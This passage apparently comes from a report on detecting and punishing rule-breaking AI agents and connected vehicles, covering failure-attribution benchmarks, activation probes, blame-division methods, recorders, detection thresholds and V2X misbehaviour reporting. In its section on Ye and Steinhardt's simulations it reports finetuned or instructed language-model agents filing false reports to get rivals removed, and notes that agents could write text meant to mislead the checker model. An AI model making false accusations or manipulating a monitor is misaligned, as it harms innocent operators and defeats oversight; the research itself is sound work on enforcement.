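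Zheng and colleagues don't state how many transcripts they used for testing, but all their percentages are consistent with 28 long transcripts and 63 short ones. If those counts are right, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the 28 long cases and the right step in 10. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 64% to 92% for the agent and 21% to 54% for the step. The older Claude Opus 4.8 identified one more step and one fewer agent correctly, a difference too small to show which model is better. Who&When has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on some of its logs.

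A judge can do fairly well at naming the agent responsible without understanding much about the failure, simply by picking an agent that is often at fault. Gemma 4B, a small open model, named the right agent in 17 of the 28 long cases but found the right step in only two.

*ReCast* (2026) describes a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed because of it, so the culprit is known for certain. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that can reveal the answer. In another benchmark, which mixes inserted errors with natural ones, a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with the language model GPT-4.1. The classifier did better on inserted errors and worse on natural failures, which are the kind an enforcer would face.

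### What a model's activations hold

Zheng and colleagues also investigated whether models fail to locate the mistake or only fail to report it. As a language model reads a transcript, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The researchers trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to recognise the failing step from these numbers. For the activations x at the end of a step, it calculates a score

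$$s(x) = w^{\top}\hat{x} + b$$

where x̂ is a rescaled version of x, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The step with the highest score is the probe's answer.

The probe found the failing step more often than the model's own written answers did. With the best prompt, the open model Qwen 7B named the right step in 14% of the short transcripts and 7% of the long ones, while the probe found it in 48% and 29%. The researchers then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the failing step and the parts that write the answer. This "grafting" raised Qwen 7B's step score on the short transcripts from 14% to 30%. On the long transcripts, it raised the step score only from 7% to 11%, and the share of cases in which the model named the right agent fell from 64% to 32%.

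The probe may have done better partly because it was trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark, while the models that answered in words were not. The researchers ran the probes only on open models with up to seven billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that the activations of Claude Opus 5 contain more information about which agent broke the rule than its answers do. A probe is also a poor basis for an accusation, because an operator who wants to dispute it gets a score but no reason.

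### What the scores mean for punishment

On the 28 long transcripts, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 cases and the right step in 10. Whenever it named the right step, it also named the right agent, so in 13 cases it named the right agent but the wrong step. In the other 5 it named the wrong agent. If a marketplace fined agents on this basis, it would fine the wrong operator in 5 cases. In another 13, the operator could truthfully deny the charge, even though its agent had caused the failure by doing something else.

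The rate of false punishment could be higher in practice, because every run in these benchmarks failed and has a culprit. An enforcer would also meet incidents in which nobody did anything wrong, and none of the scores in the table is a false positive rate. When Du and Chen gave language-model judges accidents, the judges always named someone.

The benchmarks also measure task failure rather than rule-breaking. A search agent that picks an unreliable website may ruin the final answer without violating any rule. An agent that reads a competitor's confidential prices may get an excellent result for its operator, and because the run succeeded, no failure-attribution tool would examine it.

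An investigator can therefore use a language model's finding to decide where to look, and the finding may justify slowing an agent down while someone checks, but it shouldn't trigger a penalty by itself. Adding more judges doesn't remove this problem. *POIROT* (2026) has the agents in a system vote privately on which of them failed. This may help a single developer with debugging, but in a market the voters would be competitors with a motive to report each other falsely.

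### Looking for a breach as well as a cause

Du and Chen's system, Audita, reports separately which duties applied to each agent, which of them the agent breached, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm resulted. A single label such as "responsible agent" would hide these distinctions, since an agent can break a rule without affecting the outcome, or contribute to the outcome while fulfilling all its duties.

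The second possibility matters because a hostile agent can create it on purpose. Suppose robot B sends a routine message whenever it delivers a crate, and a rogue robot decides to give a dangerous command if and only if it sees B's message. If an investigator replays the incident without the message, the harm disappears, so B is a cause of it. A better test of causation would give the same result, so the investigator has to clear B on the grounds that sending the message broke no rule.

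Audita works from signed messages. Each message includes its author, the earlier messages it responds to, and its intended effect. The system discards commands whose effects never arrived, then replays the incident, leaving out one remaining command at a time, to see whether the harm would still have occurred. It also treats a missing halt signal as a possible cause. It grades each cause between 0 and 1. For example, two commands that were each sufficient to cause the harm get one half apiece. The grades measure involvement and need not add up to 1, so they can't be used directly as shares of a fine.

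Du and Chen prove that their method never finds a rule-following agent culpable, assuming that an investigator can rerun every component exactly, that all influence between agents passes through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. Commercially hosted models usually can't be rerun exactly, so replaying them gives only statistical support. Robots that push, block or watch each other influence one another outside the recorded channel. Du and Chen tested the method on language-model test systems and on a benchmark they built themselves, based on the structure of real robot accidents.

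### Dividing a loss between several rule-breakers

Sometimes the enforcer establishes that several agents' breaches together caused one loss. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares five ways of dividing the blame. All five are based on how much better the outcome would have been if one agent, or a group of agents, had behaved differently.

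For example, two vehicles, A and B, might together cause a loss of 10. The loss would have been 6 lower if A alone had obeyed the rules, 2 lower if B alone had, and 10 lower if both had.

The simplest method measures how much of the loss each agent could have avoided by obeying the rule while the other's behaviour stayed the same. The paper calls this single-agent counterfactual the "marginal contribution". It assigns 6 to A and 2 to B. It leaves the remaining 2 unassigned because both vehicles had to obey to avoid that part of the loss.

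The Shapley value, a method from the theory of cooperative games, assigns the whole loss. It imagines correcting the vehicles one after the other and averages over the possible orders. If A is corrected before B, A's correction saves 6 and B's then saves the remaining 4. In the opposite order, B's correction saves 2 and A's saves 8. The averages are

$$\beta_A = \frac{6 + 8}{2} = 7, \qquad \beta_B = \frac{4 + 2}{2} = 3$$

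The other three methods are variations on these ideas. The Banzhaf index gives every possible group of other agents equal weight, which makes no difference when there are only two agents. "Max-efficient rationality" assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any agent or group for more than it could have prevented. "Average participation", which Triantafyllou and colleagues designed, splits what each group could have prevented equally among the members who matter, then averages the results across groups.

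| Method | Blame on A | Blame on B | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Banzhaf index | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Single-agent counterfactual | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Average participation | 3.67 | 2.33 | 4 |

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can have all of the following properties:

- It assigns the whole loss, no more and no less.
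- It gives equal blame to agents that contributed equally.
- It gives no blame to an agent whose behaviour made no difference in any combination.
- It never increases an agent's blame for behaviour that leads to an equal or better result, given what the others do.

The Shapley value lacks the last of these properties, which matters most for incentives. In the example, suppose B expects A to break the rules and brakes early, which reduces the loss from 10 to 9. If A had obeyed, B's early braking would have been unnecessary and would have raised the loss from 4 to 6. B's Shapley value therefore rises from 3 to 3.5, even though B made the accident less serious. Under the single-agent counterfactual, B's blame falls from 2 to 1.

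The single-agent counterfactual has a different weakness when agents can substitute for one another. In the paper's simulation, four agents all fail to act. If any one of them could have prevented the loss, the method assigns the full loss to each, for a total of four times the loss. If preventing it required two agents, none could have done so alone, and the method assigns no blame. Operators could exploit this by breaking a rule together. In both cases, the Shapley value divides exactly the full loss among the agents.

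Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no single method is best. An enforcer that mainly wants agents to behave carefully has a reason to prefer the single-agent counterfactual, while one that must recover the full loss needs something like the Shapley value. The enforcer should publish its choice in advance, because after an accident A's operator will argue for whichever method assigns A the least blame.

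The paper compares each agent's behaviour with the best possible behaviour, so a third vehicle that kept every rule could still be blamed for not making an exceptional swerve out of the way. Punishment needs the comparison used in the example, between what happened and what would have happened if the agent had obeyed. Under that comparison, a vehicle that did obey makes no difference to the outcome in any combination, so all five methods assign it zero blame.

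### When the enforcer isn't sure what the agents would have done

These calculations require the enforcer to know each agent's policy, the rule the agent uses to choose actions in every situation. Usually the enforcer can only estimate this policy from past behaviour. In simulations by Triantafyllou and colleagues, enforcers that treated the estimate as the truth typically blamed agents too much, and the error grew with the uncertainty of the estimate.

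Their remedy is "Blackstone consistency", named after the English jurist who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. For each agent separately, the enforcer considers every policy that fits the evidence and assigns the lowest blame that any of them would produce. Suppose that B's obedience alone would have saved somewhere between 0 and 4, while the other figures in the example are certain. A's Shapley value then lies between 6 and 8, and B's lies between 2 and 4, so the enforcer assigns 6 to A and 2 to B. Using the midpoints would give 7 and 3, which is 1 too high for A if B's obedience alone would have saved 4.

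The drawback is that weaker evidence leads to less blame in total. In the simulations, the single-agent counterfactual and max-efficient rationality methods assigned no blame under even modest uncertainty. An operator may then benefit from keeping poor records. Audita addresses this by marking missing evidence and identifying whose it was, so that destroying a record never produces a clean acquittal. A market could treat failure to keep a required record as a violation in itself, which is much easier to prove than a share of the responsibility for an accident.

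The number of calculations also grows quickly with the number of agents. The simulations had only two or four agents, while an incident with 20 vehicles would have more than a million groups to consider. Dividing blame formally is therefore practical for small incidents with a reliable simulator, but less practical for a motorway pile-up.

### Inputs, outputs and clocks

Nobody can reconstruct most of this evidence afterwards, so an enforcer has to arrange to record it before switching the system on. The record should include inputs. TraceElephant found that the share of correctly identified steps fell by almost half without inputs and metadata. For a language-model agent, this means storing its instructions, the messages it received, its tool results and the model version. For a robot, it means storing sensor readings as well as movements. The EU has postponed the AI Act's record-keeping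 duty for high-risk systems, which Du and Chen describe as already in force.

Records from different agents also need a common time. If the clocks of two agents may be wrong by up to ε₁ and ε₂, an investigator can tell which of two events came first only when

$$|t_1 - t_2| > \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

Suppose two warehouse robots collide at a crossing, and their logs show that they entered it 0.15 seconds apart. If each clock may be off by 0.1 seconds, the logs can't be used to tell which robot had the right of way. Messages that cite earlier messages, as in Audita, can be put in order without clocks, because a reply can't precede the message it answers. But two robots that drive into the same space send no such messages, so working out which entered first requires synchronised clocks.

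### An identity that lasts

Identifying the right agent does little good if it can then change its name. People can't easily change their fingerprints or their acquaintances, a difficulty Leibo and colleagues call "identity friction". Agents have almost none, so a barred agent can return under a new name. An operator can also install a different model under an old name, and the new model is then judged on the old one's record.

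Leibo and colleagues propose measures to make it harder for agents to change identity. A registrar would check who the operator is before issuing a credential, record a fingerprint of the agent's code, and perhaps require a deposit that the agent forfeits for violations. Other software would look for punished agents that return under a new identity. In an alternative they describe, an agent's identity consists of its relationships. The agent could operate only while a supervisor, an organisation or a group of peers took responsibility for monitoring it, and these parties could face milder sanctions if it did harm.

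For automated punishment, the most useful of these measures is linking each agent to its operator. If the penalty record belongs to the operator, an agent can't escape it by taking a new name. The link also helps because an operator's agents can share a fault. When fifty delivery vans run the same software and one of them ignores a closed lane, excluding that van leaves forty-nine others with the same fault.

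The link between an agent and its operator can fail. An operator can hide behind several companies, just as the attacker in the restaking example split its money between two identities. Leibo and colleagues expect that some agents will have no owner anyone can find, for instance because the owner has died and the agent pays its own server costs. They suggest sanctioning such an agent directly, as maritime law allows a court to seize a ship when its owner is out of reach. A private marketplace can more simply refuse entry to any agent without a verified operator. This is harder on a public road, where registration must also protect people's privacy. The V2X design in the opening example deals with this conflict by changing certificates often and letting only certain offices link them.

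### Recorders in robots and vehicles

Robots and vehicles need a recorder that survives an accident and that the accused operator can't secretly edit. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor data and relevant data on the robot's internal state, so that investigators could find out what the robot had detected and why it acted. IEEE 7001, a technical standard for autonomous systems, sets graded levels of transparency for different groups, including accident investigators. The standard is voluntary, so a robot fleet has such recorders only if its operator, a customer or a regulator insists on them.

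Cars are further along, since the EU has required an event data recorder in all new cars since July 2024. The recorder stores values such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. To protect privacy, the law forbids it to store anything that identifies the individual vehicle or its owner, and allows authorities to use the data only for accident research and analysis. A reckless merge that forces another driver to brake but causes no collision would normally leave no record in it.

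UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane. It requires a separate data store that records when the automated system was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. These records can show whether the person or the machine was driving, which is essential for deciding who should answer for a violation. But the store records times only to the second, and a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres in one second. The store also doesn't hold the sensor data that would show what the car had detected.

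Neither device was designed for vehicles that report and punish each other. A road authority that wanted to penalise reckless merging would need more records from both vehicles, with more precise timing, and a lawful way to link those records to an operator. Without these records, it could not check one car's report about another.

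## Weighing accusations and setting the threshold for punishment

Even a complete record usually leaves some doubt about whether an agent broke a rule. The enforcer then has to estimate the probability that the accused agent is guilty and decide how high that probability must be to justify a penalty.

### Why an accurate detector can punish mostly innocent agents

Suppose 10,000 agents trade in a market and 100 of them break a rule. A detector with a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% flags 90 of the 100 violators and 99 of the 9,900 agents that kept the rule. An enforcer that punishes every flagged agent therefore punishes more innocent agents than guilty ones.

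The probability that a flagged agent is guilty depends on the base rate b, the share of all agents that break the rule:

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{b \cdot \text{TPR}}{b \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-b) \cdot \text{FPR}} = \frac{90}{90 + 99} \approx 0.48$$

| Violators among 10,000 agents | Violators flagged | Innocent agents flagged | Probability that a flagged agent is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
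| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

The same detector's accusations are much less reliable in a market where few agents break the rules, so they become less reliable as punishment deters violations. If fines cut the number of violators from 1,000 to 100, the share of innocent agents among those punished rises from 9% to 52%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

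A second piece of evidence helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first. Suppose the enforcer punishes only agents that two such detectors both flag. Together they flag 81 of the violators and only about one innocent agent, so the probability of guilt rises to about 99%. But errors often have a common cause, and ten cars that rely on the same outdated map provide hardly more evidence than one. If half of the first detector's false alarms come from an outdated map that the second detector also uses, both detectors still flag about 50 innocent agents, and the probability of guilt is only 62%.

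### How sure the enforcer must be

Let p be the probability that the accused agent is guilty, C₁ the cost of a false punishment and C₂ the cost of a missed violation. If the enforcer punishes, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C₁. If it does nothing, the expected cost is pC₂. Punishing is better when

$$(1-p)\,C_1 < p\,C_2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

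If punishing an innocent agent does 9 times as much harm as missing a violator, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. In the example, a flagged agent has only a 0.48 probability of being a violator, so the detector's flag doesn't justify a penalty. To pass the threshold while catching the same 90 violators, the detector would have to flag fewer than 10 innocent agents instead of 99, a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

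Someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error, and the choice depends on the penalty. A wrongful expulsion may ruin a small seller, while a wrongful one-hour pause does little harm. If a mistaken pause has a weight of 1 and failing to pause a real violator has a weight of 4, the threshold for pausing is a 0.2 probability of a violation. The enforcer could then pause an agent with a probability of 0.48 to contain it, but not expel it.

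The formula leaves out the option of investigating further. Suppose a reliable check carries a loss of 0.2 on the same scale. At p = 0.48, the expected loss is about 4.7 for punishing and 0.48 for doing nothing, so checking is the best choice. With these values, checking is best whenever p is between 0.2 and about 0.98. Below that range, doing nothing has the lowest expected loss, and above it, punishing without a check does.

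The threshold applies to a probability, but most detectors produce a score that only looks like one. For example, *IPEK*, which proposes the trust scheme that revokes a vehicle only after several bad rounds, tuned four ways of computing trust on the same simulated traffic. The best cut-offs for revoking a vehicle were 0.39, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.0001, all on a scale from 0 to 1. An enforcer can convert scores to probabilities by having people investigate a sample of past cases with similar scores and calculating the fraction of agents that were guilty. If it samples only cases in which the operator complained, that fraction will be misleading, because many operators never complain.

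### When rivals make the accusations

A detector has nothing to gain from a false alarm, but an agent that reports a competitor may. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this problem at the University of California, Berkeley, by simulating language-model agents that could report each other. They built three environments:

- In social media marketing, each agent promotes a product, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like best. The norms come from Meta's advertising policies and forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
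- In the chatbot competition, two agents answer the same request and five simulated users choose the better answer. The norms come from OpenAI's policies.
- In the fishery, up to 20 agents take fish from one lake. The norms come from a United Nations code of conduct for fisheries.

A run lasts up to 15 rounds, and an agent the system removes earns nothing for the rest of it. Half the agents are good and half are bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by finetuning a model (training it further) on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. The examples were unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fishing. They trained matching good agents on good advice and secure code. Other bad agents were ordinary models given hostile instructions of three strengths: to win at any cost, to win at any cost with a hint that reports can remove competitors, or explicitly to use reports to remove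 competitors.

At first, any report led to immediate removal. In marketing and the chatbot competition, the finetuned bad agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the good agents, although nobody had trained or told them to. One wrote in its reasoning that it would report another agent for selling a competing product. The system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in both environments.

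In the fishery, by contrast, the finetuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. The lake can regrow at most 225 fish in a round, while each agent may take 100, so an agent that reports an overfisher protects its own future catch. A marketing agent, however, gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not. This difference suggests that the finetuned agents responded to incentives. But agents instructed to win at any cost filed so many false reports in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds.

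The pattern also appeared with a second base model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the marketing environment, finetuning on 20,000 examples instead of 10,000 increased the number of false reports. Adding competitors made no clear difference.

One weakness of the chatbot result is an instruction that Ye and Steinhardt added because agents seldom reported anyone at first. They told agents to think each round about how to improve their leaderboard position and whether their last opponent had broken a norm. Pairing these may have encouraged some agents to connect them. Good and bad agents received the same instruction, however, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, and the marketing agents abused reports without it.

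### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. Naive, the rule described above, removes every agent that anyone reports. Checked has a small language model score each report 0, 0.5 or 1, based on the accused agent's recent actions and the reporter's stated reason, and removes the agent only if the score is 1. A reporter whose accusation fails loses nothing and can try again in the next round.

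Backfire discourages this by removing the reporter when the checker finds a report invalid. It treats an honest mistake the same as a malicious report, and it can remove a truthful reporter if the checker makes an error.

RepVote keeps a reputation ρ for each reporter:

$$\rho = \frac{\alpha + v}{\alpha + \beta + v + f}$$

In this formula, v is the number of an agent's reports that the checker confirmed and f is the number it rejected. The constants α = 2 and β = 1 give a newcomer a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score, and the checker examines the case only when that score reaches 2/3. After the check, the score returns to zero and the reputation of every agent that contributed to it changes.

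A newcomer can therefore start a check alone. If the checker rejects the newcomer's first report, the newcomer's reputation falls to 2/4 = 0.5, and its next accusation needs support from another agent. This reduces the number of checks on reports from unreliable agents and gives those agents less influence over who is checked.

RepVote has a loophole, because true reports can pay for false ones. An agent that files two true reports for every false one keeps its reputation at 2/3 forever. EscRepVote closes the loophole by making each false report more expensive than the last:

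$$\rho_{\text{esc}} = \frac{\alpha + v}{\alpha + \beta + v + k\,(1 + 2 + \dots + f)}, \qquad k = 3$$

After 4 confirmed and 2 rejected reports, RepVote gives (2 + 4)/(3 + 4 + 2) = 6/9, or 0.67. EscRepVote replaces the final 2 in the denominator with 3 × (1 + 2) = 9, which gives 6/16 = 0.375. After 8 confirmed and 4 rejected reports, RepVote still gives 10/15 = 0.67, but EscRepVote gives 10/41 = 0.24. The table also shows an intermediate version that counts every rejected report three times, without escalation.

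| Confirmed reports | Rejected reports | RepVote | Each false report counts three times | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.375 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

If an agent keeps lying in one report out of three, its reputation levels off at 0.40 under the intermediate version but continues towards zero under EscRepVote. To keep a reputation of at least 2/3, an agent with f false reports needs 2f true ones under RepVote, 6f under the intermediate version and 3f(f + 1) under EscRepVote. An agent filing 300 reports in total could therefore stay at or above 2/3 with up to 100 false reports under RepVote, 42 under the intermediate version and 9 under EscRepVote.

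The same arithmetic eventually lowers the reputations of honest reporters. Suppose an honest agent is wrong in one report out of 20. Under EscRepVote, its reputation falls below 2/3 at its sixth mistake, after about 120 reports, and keeps falling because the formula counts every past mistake. The simulations were too short for this to matter much, but in a market that runs for years, the most active honest reporters would lose their influence first. A long-running system should let old mistakes expire. It also needs to stop agents from changing identity, since a discredited reporter that returns under a new name starts again at 2/3.

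### Why no mechanism won everywhere

As a run continues, a mechanism removes more agents, so its true positive rate and its false positive rate both rise from zero. Ye and Steinhardt plotted the first rate against the second. Removing agents at random would produce a diagonal line. Their measure, the normalised AUC ("area under the curve"), divides the area under the mechanism's curve by the area under the diagonal over the same range of false positive rates. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than chance. If the two rates rise in constant proportion, the score equals the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate.

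| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing | Told to win at any cost | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Given a hint about reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
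| Chatbots | Finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots | Told to win at any cost | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots | Given a hint about reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery | Finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishery | Told to win at any cost | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
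| Fishery | Given a hint about reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Backfire has the most wins, five, but also the lowest score in the table. It does well when bad agents file many false reports, because each one gives the enforcer a reason to remove the agent that filed it. When false reports are rarer, more of its punishments result from honest mistakes and errors by the checker. It did worse than chance with finetuned chatbots.

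EscRepVote never removes an agent for filing a false report, so good agents aren't removed for a mistaken one. Removing bad agents can take longer, though, because others must report them first. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77. In 8 settings it also used less computing for checks than Checked did. An enforcer that doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect has good reason to prefer it. Checking alone did best for marketing and chatbot agents that had orders to win but no hint about abusing reports, probably because these agents filed fewer false reports.

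Some of the differences between mechanisms may be noise. In a separate test of the constant k, EscRepVote with k = 3 scored 3.40 against finetuned marketing agents, averaged over four random seeds (starting points for the simulation), but the main experiment gave 2.76 for the same setting with eight seeds. Those two scores differ by 0.64, which is more than the 0.46 between 2.76 and RepVote's 2.30. The evidence that checking reports helps is stronger, since Checked beat Naive in 11 of 12 settings and tied in the other.

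### What the simulation leaves open

Half the agents in these simulations are violators, which makes the enforcer's job unusually easy. At that rate, if a mechanism's true positive rate is 2.76 times its false positive rate, an agent it removes has a 73% chance (2.76/3.76) of being guilty. If only 1% of agents were violators and the ratio stayed the same, the mechanism would remove about 36 innocent agents for each guilty one. Even with half the agents guilty, reaching the 0.9 threshold requires a ratio above 9, and the highest ratio in the table is 7.65. None of the five mechanisms is accurate enough to expel agents automatically when a false punishment is nine times as harmful as a missed violation.

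The measurements of guilt are also uncertain. Ye and Steinhardt used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to decide which agents had broken the norms. Its decisions matched those of a more capable model for 81% to 89% of agents. GPT-5 mini mostly erred by missing violations. In the fishery sample, the more capable model found violations by 81 of the 218 agents that GPT-5 mini had cleared. Some of the removals that the study counts as false punishments were therefore probably justified, and the actual false positive rates may be lower than reported.

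The study counts an agent as guilty if it broke any norm at any time in the run, so a removal can count as correct even if the report accused the agent of something it didn't do. Several of the norms are also vague. The chatbot norms, for example, require useful and relevant answers, so one judge could find a violation where another sees only a mediocre answer. Removal for the rest of the run is a severe penalty for violations that depend on a judge's opinion.

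Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that real agents aren't simply good or bad, and that a sophisticated opponent could attack the checker directly. The checker is Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model chosen because it takes little compute to run. It reads text written by the accused agent and by the accuser, and either could include words meant to mislead it. Removal was the only penalty in the study, and the accused agent could not answer the report.

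### How vehicles accuse each other

Connected vehicles have the same problem, and there are published standards for how to report. Cars sign their messages, but a signature shows only the sender. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out that a compromised vehicle, or one with tampered sensors, can send a false position that passes every cryptographic check. Other vehicles therefore have to judge whether the content is plausible.

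The current European specification, which ETSI published in January 2026, sorts these checks into five classes. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Class | What the receiving vehicle compares | Example | Evidence in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Values within one message | A lorry claims to be driving at 900 km/h | The message |
| 2 | Several messages of one type from the same sender | A car jumps 500 metres in a tenth of a second | At least two messages |
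| 3 | A message and local knowledge, such as a map | A car claims to be inside a building | The message, sometimes with the local data |
| 4 | A message and the receiver's own sensors | Radar shows an empty lane where a car claims to be | The message, sometimes with the sensor readings |
| 5 | Messages of different types, or from different senders | Two cars claim the same spot | At least two messages |

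A vehicle that detects a problem decides whether to report it, using criteria that ETSI leaves to the manufacturer. The report must include the original suspicious messages so that the misbehaviour authority can examine them independently. The vehicle signs and encrypts the report and stores it until it has a connection, perhaps at a charging station or a garage. It may delete old reports when storage runs short, so the authority's evidence may be late and incomplete. The service also carries only accusations, so a car that saw the accused vehicle behave normally cannot report that.

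ETSI asks the authority to perform "sufficient data analysis" on the reports, but its specification covers the reporting service and sets no standard of proof. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* has a managing body write guidelines for correct and fair revocations, but leaves the method for identifying offenders to later work. *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* describes a scenario in which the authority revokes a vehicle once the number of reports reaches some threshold. That number isn't a probability of guilt, because it doesn't account for the base rate of guilt or for whether the accusers made the same error.

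In the American design, the authority puts the vehicle on the revocation list and on an internal blacklist that prevents it from obtaining new certificates. According to *A Transparent Distributed Ledger-based Certificate Revocation Scheme for VANETs* (Tesei, Lattuca and colleagues, 2020), authorities in Europe could only refuse new certificates and wait for the old ones to expire. Because a vehicle could load certificates for three months in advance, others might go on trusting a known offender for that long. Tesei and colleagues consider this too dangerous for real traffic. However, the delay also leaves time to correct a mistake before a wrongly accused vehicle loses anything, an advantage they don't discuss.

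*Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* found flaws in two protocols in which a vehicle disables its own credentials when the authority orders it to, then sends a confirmation. In one, a vehicle could avoid revocation by changing its certificate before the order arrived. In the other, an attacker could forge the confirmation, so the authority would believe it had excluded a vehicle that was still sending messages.

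### How an innocent or faulty vehicle gets caught

The first risk is that the accuser is faulty. If a car's positioning unit is three metres off, every honest neighbour may seem to be in the wrong place, and the car may report them all. Checks in classes 3 and 4 are vulnerable to this because the accuser supplies half of the comparison. In class 5, two contradictory messages show that at least one sender is wrong but not which one.

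Checks in classes 1 and 2 give better evidence, because the authority can repeat them using only the accused vehicle's signed messages. They show that the messages were wrong, but not why. Both ETSI and the American design count unintentional false messages as misbehaviour. If the authority treats misbehaviour as proof of guilt, it will get the threshold calculation wrong, because p will be the probability that a message was false instead of the probability that someone is to blame.

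Privacy protection makes it harder to count witnesses. Reporters, like the vehicles they accuse, sign with short-lived certificates, and ETSI requires a report format that doesn't let the authority link these certificates to a vehicle's permanent identity. A dishonest vehicle could therefore change certificates and pose as several witnesses. An authority that relies on the number of reports needs a way to check that they come from different vehicles, such as a separate office that checks only this and doesn't reveal who the reporters are.

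An attacker could also take over the system itself. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* lists widespread revocation of innocent devices as a possible attack. It concludes that this would not directly endanger lives, because the system's designers assumed that messages would only warn drivers, not control the car. If vehicles brake or merge in response to messages, that assumption fails, and wrongly revoking a device or missing an attacker does more harm.

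### How often these systems accuse honest vehicles

The available measurements come from simulations. *IPEK* simulated 150 vehicles driving on a grid of streets for 1,000 seconds. Attackers lied about hazards, and in half of the attack types they also lied about whether other vehicles had told the truth. Honest vehicles sometimes misjudged hazards. A central authority revoked any vehicle whose trust score stayed below the cut-off for three updates in a row, with updates 50 seconds apart. The table shows the share of honest vehicles that each method revoked when attackers made up at most 25% of traffic.

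| Method | Honest vehicles revoked |
|---|---|
| IPEK | 0.9% to 15.5% |
| Beta reputation, which uses a formula like RepVote's | 7.8% to 49.7% |
| TCEMD, an older scheme that ignores earlier rounds | 26.0% to 41.4% |

IPEK did better partly because it accounts for how serious each event was. Two false reports about a severe hazard, such as an accident near a school, reduce one vehicle's trust in another from 0.5 to below 0.1. It takes 29 false reports about a trivial hazard to cause the same loss, because a disagreement about a trivial hazard is more likely to be an innocent error. IPEK also gives less weight to reporters that regularly disagree with other witnesses.

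The way a system combines old and new evidence can make a wrong finding permanent. IPEK divides the evidence about each vehicle into trust, risk and uncertainty. Suppose the authority's record on a vehicle is 100% risk, and new evidence is 80% favourable. Under Dempster's rule, a common way to combine evidence, the record stays at 100% risk however much favourable evidence follows. Yager's rule, which IPEK uses, counts the conflict as uncertainty. The record becomes 20% risk and 80% uncertainty, and the vehicle can regain trust later.

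Even IPEK's better figures are poor by the standard of the base-rate example. Among 10,000 vehicles with 100 attackers, false positive rates of 0.9% and 15.5% would mean revoking about 89 and 1,535 honest vehicles. If the system caught every attacker, the probability that a revoked vehicle was guilty would be 53% at the lower rate and 6% at the higher. The real false positive rate would probably be lower with so few attackers, since attackers made some of the false accusations in the simulation. But it would not be zero, since the motorway simulation produced false positives even when every vehicle was honest.

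The cut-offs in this experiment also gave no special weight to innocent vehicles. The author chose them to maximise the F1-score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of attackers revoked, FP the number of honest vehicles revoked and FN the number of attackers missed. A false punishment and a missed attacker reduce the score equally. An authority that considers a false punishment nine times as bad as a missed attacker would have to choose a stricter cut-off, which would miss more attackers.

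IPEK also assumes that each vehicle uses one permanent identity number, so the authority knows how many witnesses there are and what each has said before. Systems that change certificates to protect privacy hide this information. When attackers coordinate both their hazard reports and their accusations, all the methods fail once attackers make up about a third of vehicles. IPEK rates each witness's credibility by comparing that witness with the others, and attackers who are a minority in the city can still be the majority at one junction.

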